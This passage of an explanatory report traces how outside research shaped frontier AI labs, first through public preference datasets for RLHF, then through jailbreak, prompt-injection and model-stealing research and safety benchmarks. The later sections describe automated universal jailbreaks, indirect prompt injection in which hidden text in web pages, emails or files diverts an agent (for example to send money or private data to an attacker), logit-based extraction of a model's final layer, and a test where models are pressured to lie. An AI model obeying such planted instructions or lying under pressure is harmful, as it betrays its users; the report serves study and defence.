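OpenAI's summarization data is narrower. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes each record as a Reddit post with two machine-written summaries, from which a human annotator picked the better one. The dataset has about 93,000 to 177,000 comparisons, depending on which parts are counted.

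If another lab trains on either dataset without hiring its makers, that counts against the hiring claim. It doesn't show that a university or volunteer group could make a dataset that labs would use, since both datasets came from labs with paid annotators and strong models of their own.

### Data from outside the labs

Outsiders without that kind of budget found other sources of judgments. Stanford's Human Preferences dataset takes its 385,563 labels from votes in 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Raw vote counts favor early comments, which are visible for longer, so the Stanford team kept a pair of comments only if the later one had the higher score. People wrote all the comments. The labels record only helpfulness, and the team warns against using them to make models less harmful. Voters can also see a comment's current score, which tends to attract more votes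 of the same kind.

Hugging Face released a similar but larger dataset based on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

LAION, a German nonprofit, started OpenAssistant in 2022 and relied on volunteers to build its dataset. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 people. Volunteers wrote the prompts and nearly all the answers, flagged spam, and ranked competing answers for points on a leaderboard. The project merged conflicting rankings with a voting rule that gives priority to the head-to-head contests with the clearest winners. Reinforcement learning on this data brought only inconsistent gains. Kilcher and colleagues suspect one reason is that volunteers had ranked answers written by people, so the reward model had never learned to compare answers like the assistant's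 own.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), from Tsinghua University and partner institutions, used GPT-4 instead of human judges. The team gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and had to give its reasons. The team showed it all four answers together so that it would apply the same standard to each. The grades yield 340,025 pairs. Zephyr was trained on this dataset.

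Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4's grades and tested whether it matched human preferences in four datasets. It picked the human-preferred answer 66.8 percent of the time. Adding human preference data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Stanford to the training raised the figure to 71.0 percent, but three of the four tests came from those same datasets. On the fourth, which had supplied no training data, accuracy rose only from 65.1 to 65.2 percent.

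Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS, the academic group behind the site, released one set of votes in 2023 and another in 2024. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI removed ties and longer conversations, which left 20,465 pairs from the first set and 34,269 from the second.

### Llama 2's reward models

The best-documented use of public preference data at a large lab is in Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Lambert thought it was the first open model on a level with ChatGPT, except at coding. Meta's report names every public dataset in its pool and gives the number of comparisons:

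| Dataset | Released by | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Hugging Face | 1,038,480 |
| Summarization | OpenAI | 176,625 |
| HH, helpful part | Anthropic | 122,387 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Stanford | 74,882 |
| HH, harmless part | Anthropic | 43,966 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | Alex Havrilla | 33,139 |
| WebGPT (answers researched online) | OpenAI | 13,333 |
| Meta's own data | Meta | 1,418,091 |

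The public comparisons total about 1.5 million, slightly more than Meta's own. Hugging Face and Stanford supplied nearly three quarters of the public ones. But Meta's conversations were much longer, so its data made up about two thirds of the text.

These figures describe the whole pool, but Meta didn't use all of it. The company trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model learned from all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and, as far as one can tell from the report, an equal amount of data from Meta's safety comparisons and the public datasets. The safety model learned from all of Meta's safety data and all of Anthropic's harmlessness data, which together made up 90 percent of its mix. The other 10 percent was helpfulness data from Meta and the public datasets. Anthropic's workers, who had never seen a Llama model, therefore helped decide what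 Llama 2 treats as harmful.

Meta first used the public data to train its early reward models while its own annotators were still at work. It later kept the data because its experiments showed no harm from it. Meta also said the variety might help the reward models generalise and make them harder to exploit, but it gives no figures for a reward model trained without the public data.

Its figures do show that public reward models performed poorly on Meta's conversations. SteamSHP-XL, which the Stanford team had trained on its own data and the helpfulness part of HH, picked the answer that Meta's annotators preferred in 52.8 percent of the helpfulness tests. OpenAssistant's reward model did so in 53.8 percent, GPT-4, with no special training for the task, in 58.6 percent, and Meta's own model in 63.2 percent. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, SteamSHP-XL did far worse than chance, at 34.2 percent,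 because it had learned to reward helpfulness, and the more helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the more harmful one.

Model size explains part of these gaps, since SteamSHP-XL has 3 billion parameters and Meta's largest Llama 2 has 70 billion. Size can't fix the other cause Meta identifies, which is that a reward model becomes less accurate when the assistant's answers differ from those in the reward model's training data. Meta therefore collected new comparisons every week on answers from the latest versions of its assistant, which a public dataset released earlier couldn't contain.

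### What the choice of data changes

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured what each public dataset adds. This is the finished version of the Tülu 2 experiment that Lambert had previewed in his Stanford lecture. The team took one model of 13 billion parameters, trained it with DPO on 14 datasets in turn, and put every version through the same 11 benchmarks. A selection of the scores, where higher is better:

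| Training data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| HH | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer (Nvidia) | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| Stanford, second version | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
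| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |

Dataset size made little difference, as HelpSteer almost matched HH with one-seventeenth as many pairs. In both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, judges grade several qualities separately, and Ivison and colleagues think this explains much of the two datasets' success. The model learned few new facts from any of the 14 datasets, as its factual score never changed by more than a point.

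The choice of data also mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On five of the datasets, the team trained the model with PPO as well as DPO, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. The best and worst datasets were 9.5 points apart, or nearly 5 without the two from Chatbot Arena.

Training on the 2023 Arena votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and training on the 2024 votes cut it to 58.1. With PPO, the 2023 votes lowered it only to 79.4. These results suggest that popular votes are an unreliable measure of good behaviour. Ivison and colleagues infer that visitors generally prefer more toxic answers. The safety tests check both for toxic text and for whether the model refuses the right requests, so visitors may also have voted against refusals.

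The safety score started at 91.8, so the other datasets had little room to improve it. HH, which Anthropic built partly to reduce harm, and Nectar, a synthetic dataset, each raised it by 1.3 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that bad preference data can reduce a model's safety than that good data improves it.

### Doubtful labels and smaller datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), from the Technical University of Munich and IBM, studied UltraFeedback, the second version of HelpSteer, a collection of programming examples, and two mixtures of earlier datasets. The larger mixture, with 272,898 pairs, came from the Allen Institute's Tulu 3. The researchers used an independent reward model to score both answers in every pair. In most of the datasets, it scored the rejected answer higher in 20 to 30 percent of the pairs.

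This doesn't mean that 20 to 30 percent of the labels are wrong. Reward models often misjudge what people prefer, as Cui and colleagues' 71 percent shows. The one Djuhera and colleagues used was also trained partly on UltraFeedback, one of the datasets they were examining. Many pairs are also close to a tie. Meta's safety reward model matched the choices of Meta's annotators on 94 percent of the pairs marked "significantly better", but on only 55 percent of those in the lowest category.

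A better test is to remove the doubtful pairs and see whether the model improves. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, keeping only the pairs where the reward model agreed with the label raised average scores by 0.7 points for a Llama model and 0.4 for a Qwen model. Keeping only pairs with a large gap between the two answers lowered scores by 1.1 and 0.7 points, respectively. So the disputed labels do a little harm, but the cruder gap filter throws away useful examples.

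Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. Their first version kept only well-written prompts with undisputed labels and high-scoring answers. It barely beat the Tulu 3 data on the Llama model (54.2 against 54.0 on average over 14 benchmarks) and did worse at following instructions and at coding, apparently because the filter had removed too many ordinary requests for information. The team put back 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code and 3,000 on general questions and reasoning. The final version has 190,000 pairs, 30 percent fewer than the Tulu 3 data, and the Llama model trained on it averaged 56.0. It also beat the Tulu 3 data on the seven other models they tried.

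None of the 14 benchmarks tests how a model handles harmful requests. A lab could copy this method to get a better assistant from less data, but it would still have to test how the filter affects safety.

### Licences and borrowed answers

A company can use a public dataset commercially only if the licence allows it. Ivison and colleagues list the terms for the datasets they used. HH and UltraFeedback have the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. HelpSteer's licence requires users to credit the source, and Stack Exchange's requires them to share adaptations on the same terms. The licence for the 2023 Chatbot Arena data allows commercial use of the visitors' prompts but not the models' answers, so companies can't use its preference pairs commercially. The 2024 release has a permissive licence for both prompts and answers. Kilcher and colleagues describe OpenAssistant's licence as "fully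 permissive".

The Stanford dataset has a weaker legal basis. The team scraped Reddit under the site's general terms, with no agreement from the company. Reddit's users own what they write, and the permission to copy and display it can be revoked. Stanford accepts no responsibility for what others do with the data. Despite the unclear licence, Meta listed nearly 75,000 of these comparisons in its training pool in 2023.

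GPT-4 supplied all the grades in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard wrote some of the answers. OpenAI's terms bar its customers from using the output to develop competing models. The Tsinghua team released the dataset under the MIT licence, which can't waive OpenAI's terms, though it is less clear whether those terms bind a company that only downloads the file.

The answers that UltraFeedback collected from other models can be replaced. Ivison and colleagues trained their model on three subsets of the dataset, each with 10,000 prompts, in which strong, middling or weak models had written the answers. The average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. GPT-4's judgments mattered more than which models had written the answers. A university would struggle to replace GPT-4 as the judge, but a frontier lab has a strong model of its own and can repeat Tsinghua's whole procedure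 without using any of the published data.

### Whose preferences these are

Early in Anthropic's data collection, about 20 workers supplied some 80 percent of the comparisons. On Mechanical Turk, the company recruited only in the United States because spot checks suggested that workers elsewhere produced worse data. It gave its workers no detailed definition of helpfulness or harm and let them use their own intuition. Models trained on HH therefore learn from these few people's judgments of what is useful or offensive.

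Recruiting more contributors doesn't necessarily make them more diverse. OpenAssistant had over 13,500 volunteers, but 89 percent of survey respondents were men, and their median age was 26. The most active volunteers also produced a disproportionate share of the data. Stanford warns of a similar skew among Reddit users, who are disproportionately male and from rich, English-speaking countries. Even deliberate recruitment can leave some groups underrepresented. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) was designed to study a range of values, but only 46 of its 1,095 participants were over 60.

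Replacing people with an AI judge removes the problem of recruiting them but concentrates decisions about values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the choice of values passes from the contributors to the judging model and whoever writes its instructions. The UltraFeedback team, for instance, picked four qualities for GPT-4 to grade, and harmlessness wasn't one of them.

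### What the labs kept

Meta's report on Llama 3, which came a year after Llama 2, lists only preference data that the company had collected itself. Meta had already replaced public example conversations with its own in Llama 2, setting aside millions of them, writing 27,540 new ones, and finding that results improved notably. It kept using public preference pairs for one generation longer, probably because the reward model only needs to learn which answer is better, and even a mediocre pair can teach it that.

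There is little evidence about other large developers. *TuCo* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning affects a model's answers, describes Llama 2, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma as trained on a mixture of public, private and synthetic instruction and preference data. It doesn't name the public datasets or specify whether Llama 3 and Gemma used any outside preference pairs. Djuhera and colleagues note that most frontier developers don't disclose their preference data.

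The pair format stayed in use longer than the outside datasets, but its adoption can't be credited to outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic were collecting pairs before any of the outside datasets in Llama 2's pool existed. Meta also says it chose pairs because they let annotators cover a wider variety of prompts.

Public data has probably influenced the labs more through research than through their training runs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared HH, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate safety labels, because earlier studies had used them so often. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tested a less resource-intensive form of training on HH and the Stanford data. DPO also depended on public data, both in its inventors' experiments and in Zephyr. Llama 2 came out before UltraFeedback, and Meta didn't list the dataset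 for Llama 3, but it did train Llama 3 with DPO, which UltraFeedback had helped to validate.

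## Jailbreak and prompt-injection research from outside the labs

Attack research is harder for a lab to ignore than a new training method or dataset because it shows a fault in a product the lab already sells. A lab that ignores DPO or a public dataset ends up, at worst, with a slightly worse model. But once outsiders publish a way to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot, the company has to respond, even if no one there wants to use the research. Journalists and worried customers then supply much of the pressure that would have to come from an advocate if the research were a training method.

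A lab can respond to a published attack and still fall well short of adopting the research behind it. The easiest response is a quick patch, which blocks that attack but may leave close variants working. A lab adopts more of the outside work if it turns the attack into a lasting test for new models, and more still if it changes how it trains the model or designs the product.

A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an attack on a model, and usually on its user too, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, divert it from the user's task.

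### Jailbreaks that carry over between models

Until 2023, people found most jailbreaks by trying out wordings by hand. On 27 July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a way to automate the process. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with many different harmful requests. The search needs access to a model's internal workings, so the team ran it on small open models, then tried the strings on commercial chatbots whose workings they couldn't see.

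| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded alone | With at least one of several strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

Claude 2's result doesn't necessarily reflect better training. The main open model used in the search was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which probably helped the strings work on OpenAI's models. Anthropic's chat website also seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model. With some preparation by hand, Zou and colleagues also got a harmful answer from Claude 2.

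Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson wrote the original version of "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", and none of them worked at a frontier lab. A later version adds two Google DeepMind researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, so anyone who checks only the latest author list would wrongly conclude that a lab helped make the discovery.

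Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that the team told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the methods earlier in the week of publication. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said the company was looking for ways to block such attacks and "there is more work to be done". OpenAI's spokeswoman thanked the researchers for the disclosure and said the company was "consistently working on making our models more robust against adversarial attacks". Google's spokesman said its Bard chatbot already had important guardrails "like the ones posited by this research".

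According to WIRED, each company blocked the attacks described in the paper almost at once but had found no way to block such attacks in general. Kolter sent the magazine some new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said, "We have thousands of these."

Zou and colleagues also released their code and AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, as a lasting test that anyone could rerun on another open model. The researchers withheld some of the strings that worked on commercial chatbots.

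A change in training is harder to trace to this paper. Zou and colleagues named adversarial training as the obvious remedy. Developers using this method attack a model during training and teach it the right response each time. The method came from image-recognition research, where it had made models less accurate on ordinary pictures, and the team left open whether language models would also get worse at ordinary tasks. Few outsiders could have tested this on a large commercial model. Alexander Robey, who studies such attacks, told Communications of the ACM that adversarial training is more challenging for generative models, and that the hardware is often available only to certain industry partners. In their July 2023 statements, the companies promised general work on robustness but didn't mention any particular change in training.

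### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Prompt injection was already a known problem by early 2023, but people thought of it as something users did to a chatbot. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) described an attack it called indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger writes the instructions and the model comes across them while working for somebody else. Its six authors worked at Saarland University, the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the company sequire technology, all outside the frontier labs.

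"Not What You've Signed Up For" (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a model will read. The researchers tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and on demonstration applications of their own. Bing Chat could read the page the user had open, so hidden text on that page could change the chatbot's behaviour. In one demonstration, the chatbot denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The researchers used local files for these tests to avoid affecting other people on the public web. They gave no success rates because they thought measuring an attack across a whole conversation was too complex for a first paper.

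The main contribution of Greshake and colleagues' paper was to explain why prompt injection works. A model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stretch of text, which blurs the line between instructions and data. Filtering out one malicious wording does little to fix this. Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but they weren't optimistic about patches. They wrote that companies' fixes for jailbreaks seemed to follow a "Whack-A-Mole" style.

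The security company Radware found a way to extract users' private information through a research tool in ChatGPT, and OpenAI introduced mitigations. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, Radware then found a successor to that attack that could also plant entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory.

### OpenAI's ranking of instructions

OpenAI published a more basic response, *The Instruction Hierarchy*, in April 2024. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that models are vulnerable largely because they give text from strangers the same authority as the developer's instructions. They trained a model to rank instructions by source. The system message, in which a developer sets up an application, comes first, then the user's messages, and then anything that arrives through a tool such as web search.

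The model can't ignore every lower-ranked instruction. If a developer sets up a bot to sell cars and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should speak Spanish. To train the model to follow compatible instructions, OpenAI split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to give the same answer it would have given to the whole request.

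For instructions hidden in web pages, the training worked roughly like this:

1. OpenAI trained a second model to plant instructions in search results, and rewarded it whenever they confused the model under attack.
2. For each question, researchers took the answer that was correct without the planted text.
3. They trained the model to give that answer with the planted text present.

Suppose a user asks for yesterday's basketball score, and one of the search results contains an instruction for the assistant to email the conversation to a stranger. The training example pairs the question and search results with an ordinary answer about the score.

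Wallace and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version trained without these examples. Resistance to attacks that try to extract the system message improved by 63 percent, and resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30 percent, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the model did worse on two tests of harmless requests that look like attacks, because it sometimes ignored or refused them. The team expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

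OpenAI announced in July 2024 that GPT-4o mini was the first model in its API to use the method. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes this kind of training as something model providers do deliberately.

Wallace and colleagues cite Greshake and colleagues for the threat of indirect injection. They credit the idea of ranking to computer operating systems, which have long given some programs more privileges than others. They also discuss a defence by Sizhe Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, who trained models to ignore any instruction in the user's input. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls OpenAI's method the first training-based response to prompt injection, but the Berkeley defence, which OpenAI cites, also used training and came earlier.

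The outsiders therefore described the threat, and OpenAI built the training data and ran the training. OpenAI also had attack expertise on its staff. Eric Wallace, the paper's first author, had earlier co-written AutoPrompt, the 2020 method that the Carnegie Mellon team extended for its automated jailbreaks. His role partly supports the hiring claim, since OpenAI had hired a researcher experienced in attacks, and he led the work on a defence.

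### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published its response to indirect injection, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, by Shi, Lin and colleagues. They take the term "indirect prompt injection" from Greshake and colleagues and cite OpenAI's paper for the point that models don't fully separate instructions from data. They say their test scenario mirrors both early internal testing and attacks that outsiders had reported publicly. All 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, though one, Chawin Sitawarin, had also co-written the Berkeley defence.

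In a typical scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise unread emails, one of which comes from an attacker. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends the user's private information to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the private information or the earlier conversation, so the same email has to work on many people.

Google built its test of Gemini around prompt injection, a threat that outsiders had named. The test uses programs that write and revise malicious text against a set of invented conversations and secrets. If a text succeeds in 30 of 100 conversations, for example, the programs try to revise it so that it succeeds in more. Google then measures the final version on conversations that weren't used in the revisions. It runs these attacks continuously against past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini.

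The test also showed that a fixed list of known attacks isn't enough to evaluate defences, because many that did well against such a list failed once the attacker made small adjustments. More capable models were sometimes easier to attack, apparently because they were better at following instructions, including malicious ones.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples from its own attacks. Shi and colleagues report that this made the model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, contrary to what much of the academic literature would predict. Training improves resistance to known attacks, but nobody can list all the possible ones, so they also call for protections in the application and the systems that run the model.

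The report is good evidence that Google changed its testing and training in response to a problem outsiders had described, but weaker evidence that Google adopted an outside method. The report credits Greshake and colleagues only with describing the attack.

### Recovering hidden parts of commercial models

In March 2024 two teams showed that customers could learn things about commercial models that the companies kept secret. In this case the victim was the lab itself. The fault came from some simple linear algebra in the last step of a language model:

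*z* = *W g*(*p*)

Here *p* is the prompt and *g*(*p*) is a list of *h* numbers the model computes from it. The matrix *W* turns these into *z*, a list of scores, one for each token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. One of Meta's early Llama models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and an *h* of 4,096.

The model's scores can vary in only *h* independent directions, however many scores it produces. In a toy model with three tokens and an *h* of two, every possible set of scores would lie on a single plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can count the directions and learn *h*, the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its size. They can also recover *W* from the same data, apart from an unknown *h*-by-*h* transformation.

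OpenAI and Google let customers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Together, these features let customers work out the complete scores, which no company showed them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

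Ten of the 14 authors worked at frontier labs, nine at Google DeepMind and one, Eric Wallace, at OpenAI. The other four were at ETH Zurich, the University of Washington and McGill University.

An outside team at the University of Southern California found the same leak and reported it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024). They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024, before OpenAI had fixed the fault, and estimated that the model's width was at most about 4,600 to 4,650. Since widths are traditionally powers of two and errors would push the figure up, they guessed 4,096. They had nobody at OpenAI to confirm this guess.

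In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team that included lab staff says it realised in October 2023 that the attack would work on commercial models and privately notified the companies in December. Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combined the two features the attack used, which made it much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never let customers adjust scores in this way, so its models weren't exposed.

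Finlayson and colleagues disagreed with the labs' approach. They argued that restricting access to probabilities wouldn't fully stop the leak, and that customers could benefit from the leak, for example by using it to detect when a company had quietly changed a model. They saw no need to change the interfaces. The companies instead chose a remedy from the paper their own employees had helped write.

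The clearest product change in these three cases is therefore not a clear outside success, because the companies made it after private warnings from a team that included their own staff. The California team would have made the leak public in March 2024 anyway, and the companies might then have made the same fix.

The change was both a quick patch and a redesign of the interface, but it did not alter the models, and other leaks remain. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used just 20 probabilities from a single reply to work out which number format several OpenAI and Gemini models use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the few scores an ordinary interface exposes can also reveal details of the input that the model was not asked about.

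### Notice, permission and rewards

The two notice periods suited different faults. The few days given in July 2023 were enough to block some known strings, but no notice period would have been long enough to fix the general problem, because nobody knew how to solve it. The 90 days given in the winter of 2023–24 were enough to change an interface.

Researchers who can't get a company's permission may have to break its terms of service to test its models. Carlini and colleagues chose five OpenAI models because those were the only commercial models they could get advance permission to test. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. They proposed that companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. More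 than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

Several labs already gave some legal protection to people who reported security flaws. Longpre and colleagues objected that Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. They also wanted labs to protect researchers' accounts, because a promise not to sue does little for a researcher who loses access halfway through a project.

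Bug bounties, in which a company pays people who report flaws, offer a safer route, but the company decides which flaws count and can limit who takes part. OpenAI's programme, which opened in April 2023, paid for ordinary software flaws but excluded jailbreaks. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected testers to attack a safeguard it had not yet released, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests.

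Outsiders can contribute attacks through public games and competitions without an invitation from a lab. In Tensor Trust, an online game, players write instructions to protect a model and try to break through other players' defences. In Gandalf, made by the security company Lakera, they try to trick a model into giving up a password. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used attacks from both games to test the instruction hierarchy. They left password-stealing attacks out of the training data to see whether the method would generalise to them. OpenAI could thus use hundreds of strangers' attempts as a ready-made dataset, without anyone having to persuade it to.

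### How robust the models are in 2026

If outside research had made models robust, attacks that have been public for years should no longer work. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, tested this in January 2026. They gave five models standard safety tests, including StrongREJECT, and then attacked them with established jailbreaks. Higher scores are safer:

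| Model | Standard tests | Known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% |

Every model did much worse under attack, and the ranking changed. Grok had the lowest score on the standard tests but came second under attack. A developer that reported only the standard tests would mislead readers about how well its model resists attack.

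Newer models have since done better on a different test. On 29 July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a public ranking of models by how much it costs to break their safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's researchers split known jailbreaks into building blocks and recombined them with a program. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

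The researchers spent $58 to jailbreak Grok 4.5 in every field they tested, and $24 to jailbreak it in hacking alone. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI acknowledges limits to these figures. They assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's tools. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The researchers also tested a selection of attacks and deliberately held some back, so a model with a high price isn't necessarily secure.

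FAR.AI published a minimum standard alongside the ranking, consisting only of defences that some developers already use. A low-ranked company can't easily claim that the standard is impossible to meet, and its customers can see that a competitor meets it. Outsiders can use this to pressure a lab without knowing anyone there, though it is too early to say whether the ranking has changed how any lab trains or protects its models.

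Some labs now also do more of the attacking themselves. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to find prompt injections by trial and error. OpenAI said the attacker had found strategies that appeared in neither its human testers' work nor outside reports. A lab can run such an attacker on a model before release, when most outsiders have no access to the model.

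The FAR.AI results suggest that the labs' own work did more than outside research to make models robust. Some of the successful jailbreaks used components that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes in public forums and code repositories. All four developers could have read the same material, so access to it can't explain why breaking one model cost $58 while two others held out past an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layers of defence, which the labs had to build themselves.

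## Outside safety tests in the labs' own model cards

When a published attack reveals a fault in one model, a safety benchmark lets a developer check every later model for the same fault. Outside groups have written benchmarks for prompt injection, lying, social bias and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Labs run some of them before a release and print the scores in their model cards, so tests are the easiest kind of outside work to trace into a lab, though it is much harder to find out whether a lab changed a model because of its score.

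### How a benchmark works

A benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, software that gives them to a model, a grader, and a rule for turning the grades into a score. In the simplest benchmarks, the tasks are multiple-choice questions and the grader is an answer key. A model that uses tools to act needs a more elaborate test.

Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024 to test resistance to prompt injection, which outside researchers had demonstrated on Bing Chat the year before. AgentDojo simulates settings where someone might use an AI agent, such as an office email account or a bank. A typical case runs roughly like this:

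1. The software sets up a pretend bank account, with tools for reading files and sending money.
2. A user gives the model an honest job, which is to pay the invoice saved in a certain file.
3. The file also contains an attacker's instruction to send money to a different account.
4. The model opens the file, since it can't do the job otherwise, and uses whatever tools it chooses until it reports back.
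5. Ordinary code inspects the account. It checks whether the model paid the invoice and, separately, whether it sent money to the attacker.

The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. The original release combines 97 legitimate tasks with various attackers' goals to make 629 cases, so a 2 percent rate would mean about 13 successful attacks.

The code checks the account itself, not the model's description of it, so a model can't pass by claiming to have resisted the attack. But a model could get a low attack success rate by doing nothing, so AgentDojo also measures how many of the legitimate tasks the model completes, and the two figures need to be read together.

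Users can add their own attacks to AgentDojo, but a lab that runs it as supplied tests only against attacks that anyone could have prepared for. Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini suggests that a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to how well a defence works. AgentDojo scores can therefore be good evidence of a problem, but only weak evidence of safety.

### Nine other tests

| Test | Made by | What it does |
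|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Gray Swan, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute | Asks a model with tools to carry out malicious jobs such as fraud |
| MASK | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company | Puts a model under pressure to lie |
| StrongREJECT | University of California, Berkeley | Makes forbidden requests, often wrapped in jailbreaks |
| XSTest | Researchers at Bocconi University, Oxford and elsewhere | Makes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process |
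| BBQ | New York University | Asks questions that invite social stereotypes |
| WMDP | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, with many academics | Asks multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks |
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety | Asks how to solve practical problems in a virology laboratory |
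| BioLP-bench | Igor Ivanov | Hides one fatal mistake in a laboratory protocol |
| Cybench | Stanford | Sets 40 hacking challenges |

WMDP, Cybench and the two biology tests measure how much a model could help someone with bad intentions. Labs usually switch off the model's safeguards to run them, and a high score is a warning. The other tests measure how the model behaves.

According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), MASK has 1,000 questions, and each one takes three steps. First, the model answers in a situation where it would gain by lying. For example, its instructions might be to promote a phone with a faulty battery, and a customer asks whether the battery is safe. The tester then finds out in a separate conversation what the model believes about the battery. Finally, the grader compares the model's answer with its belief. An answer counts as a lie only if the belief is consistent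 and the answer contradicts it. Lies are scored as a share of all the questions, so a model with inconsistent beliefs can look more honest than it is.

### xAI's record

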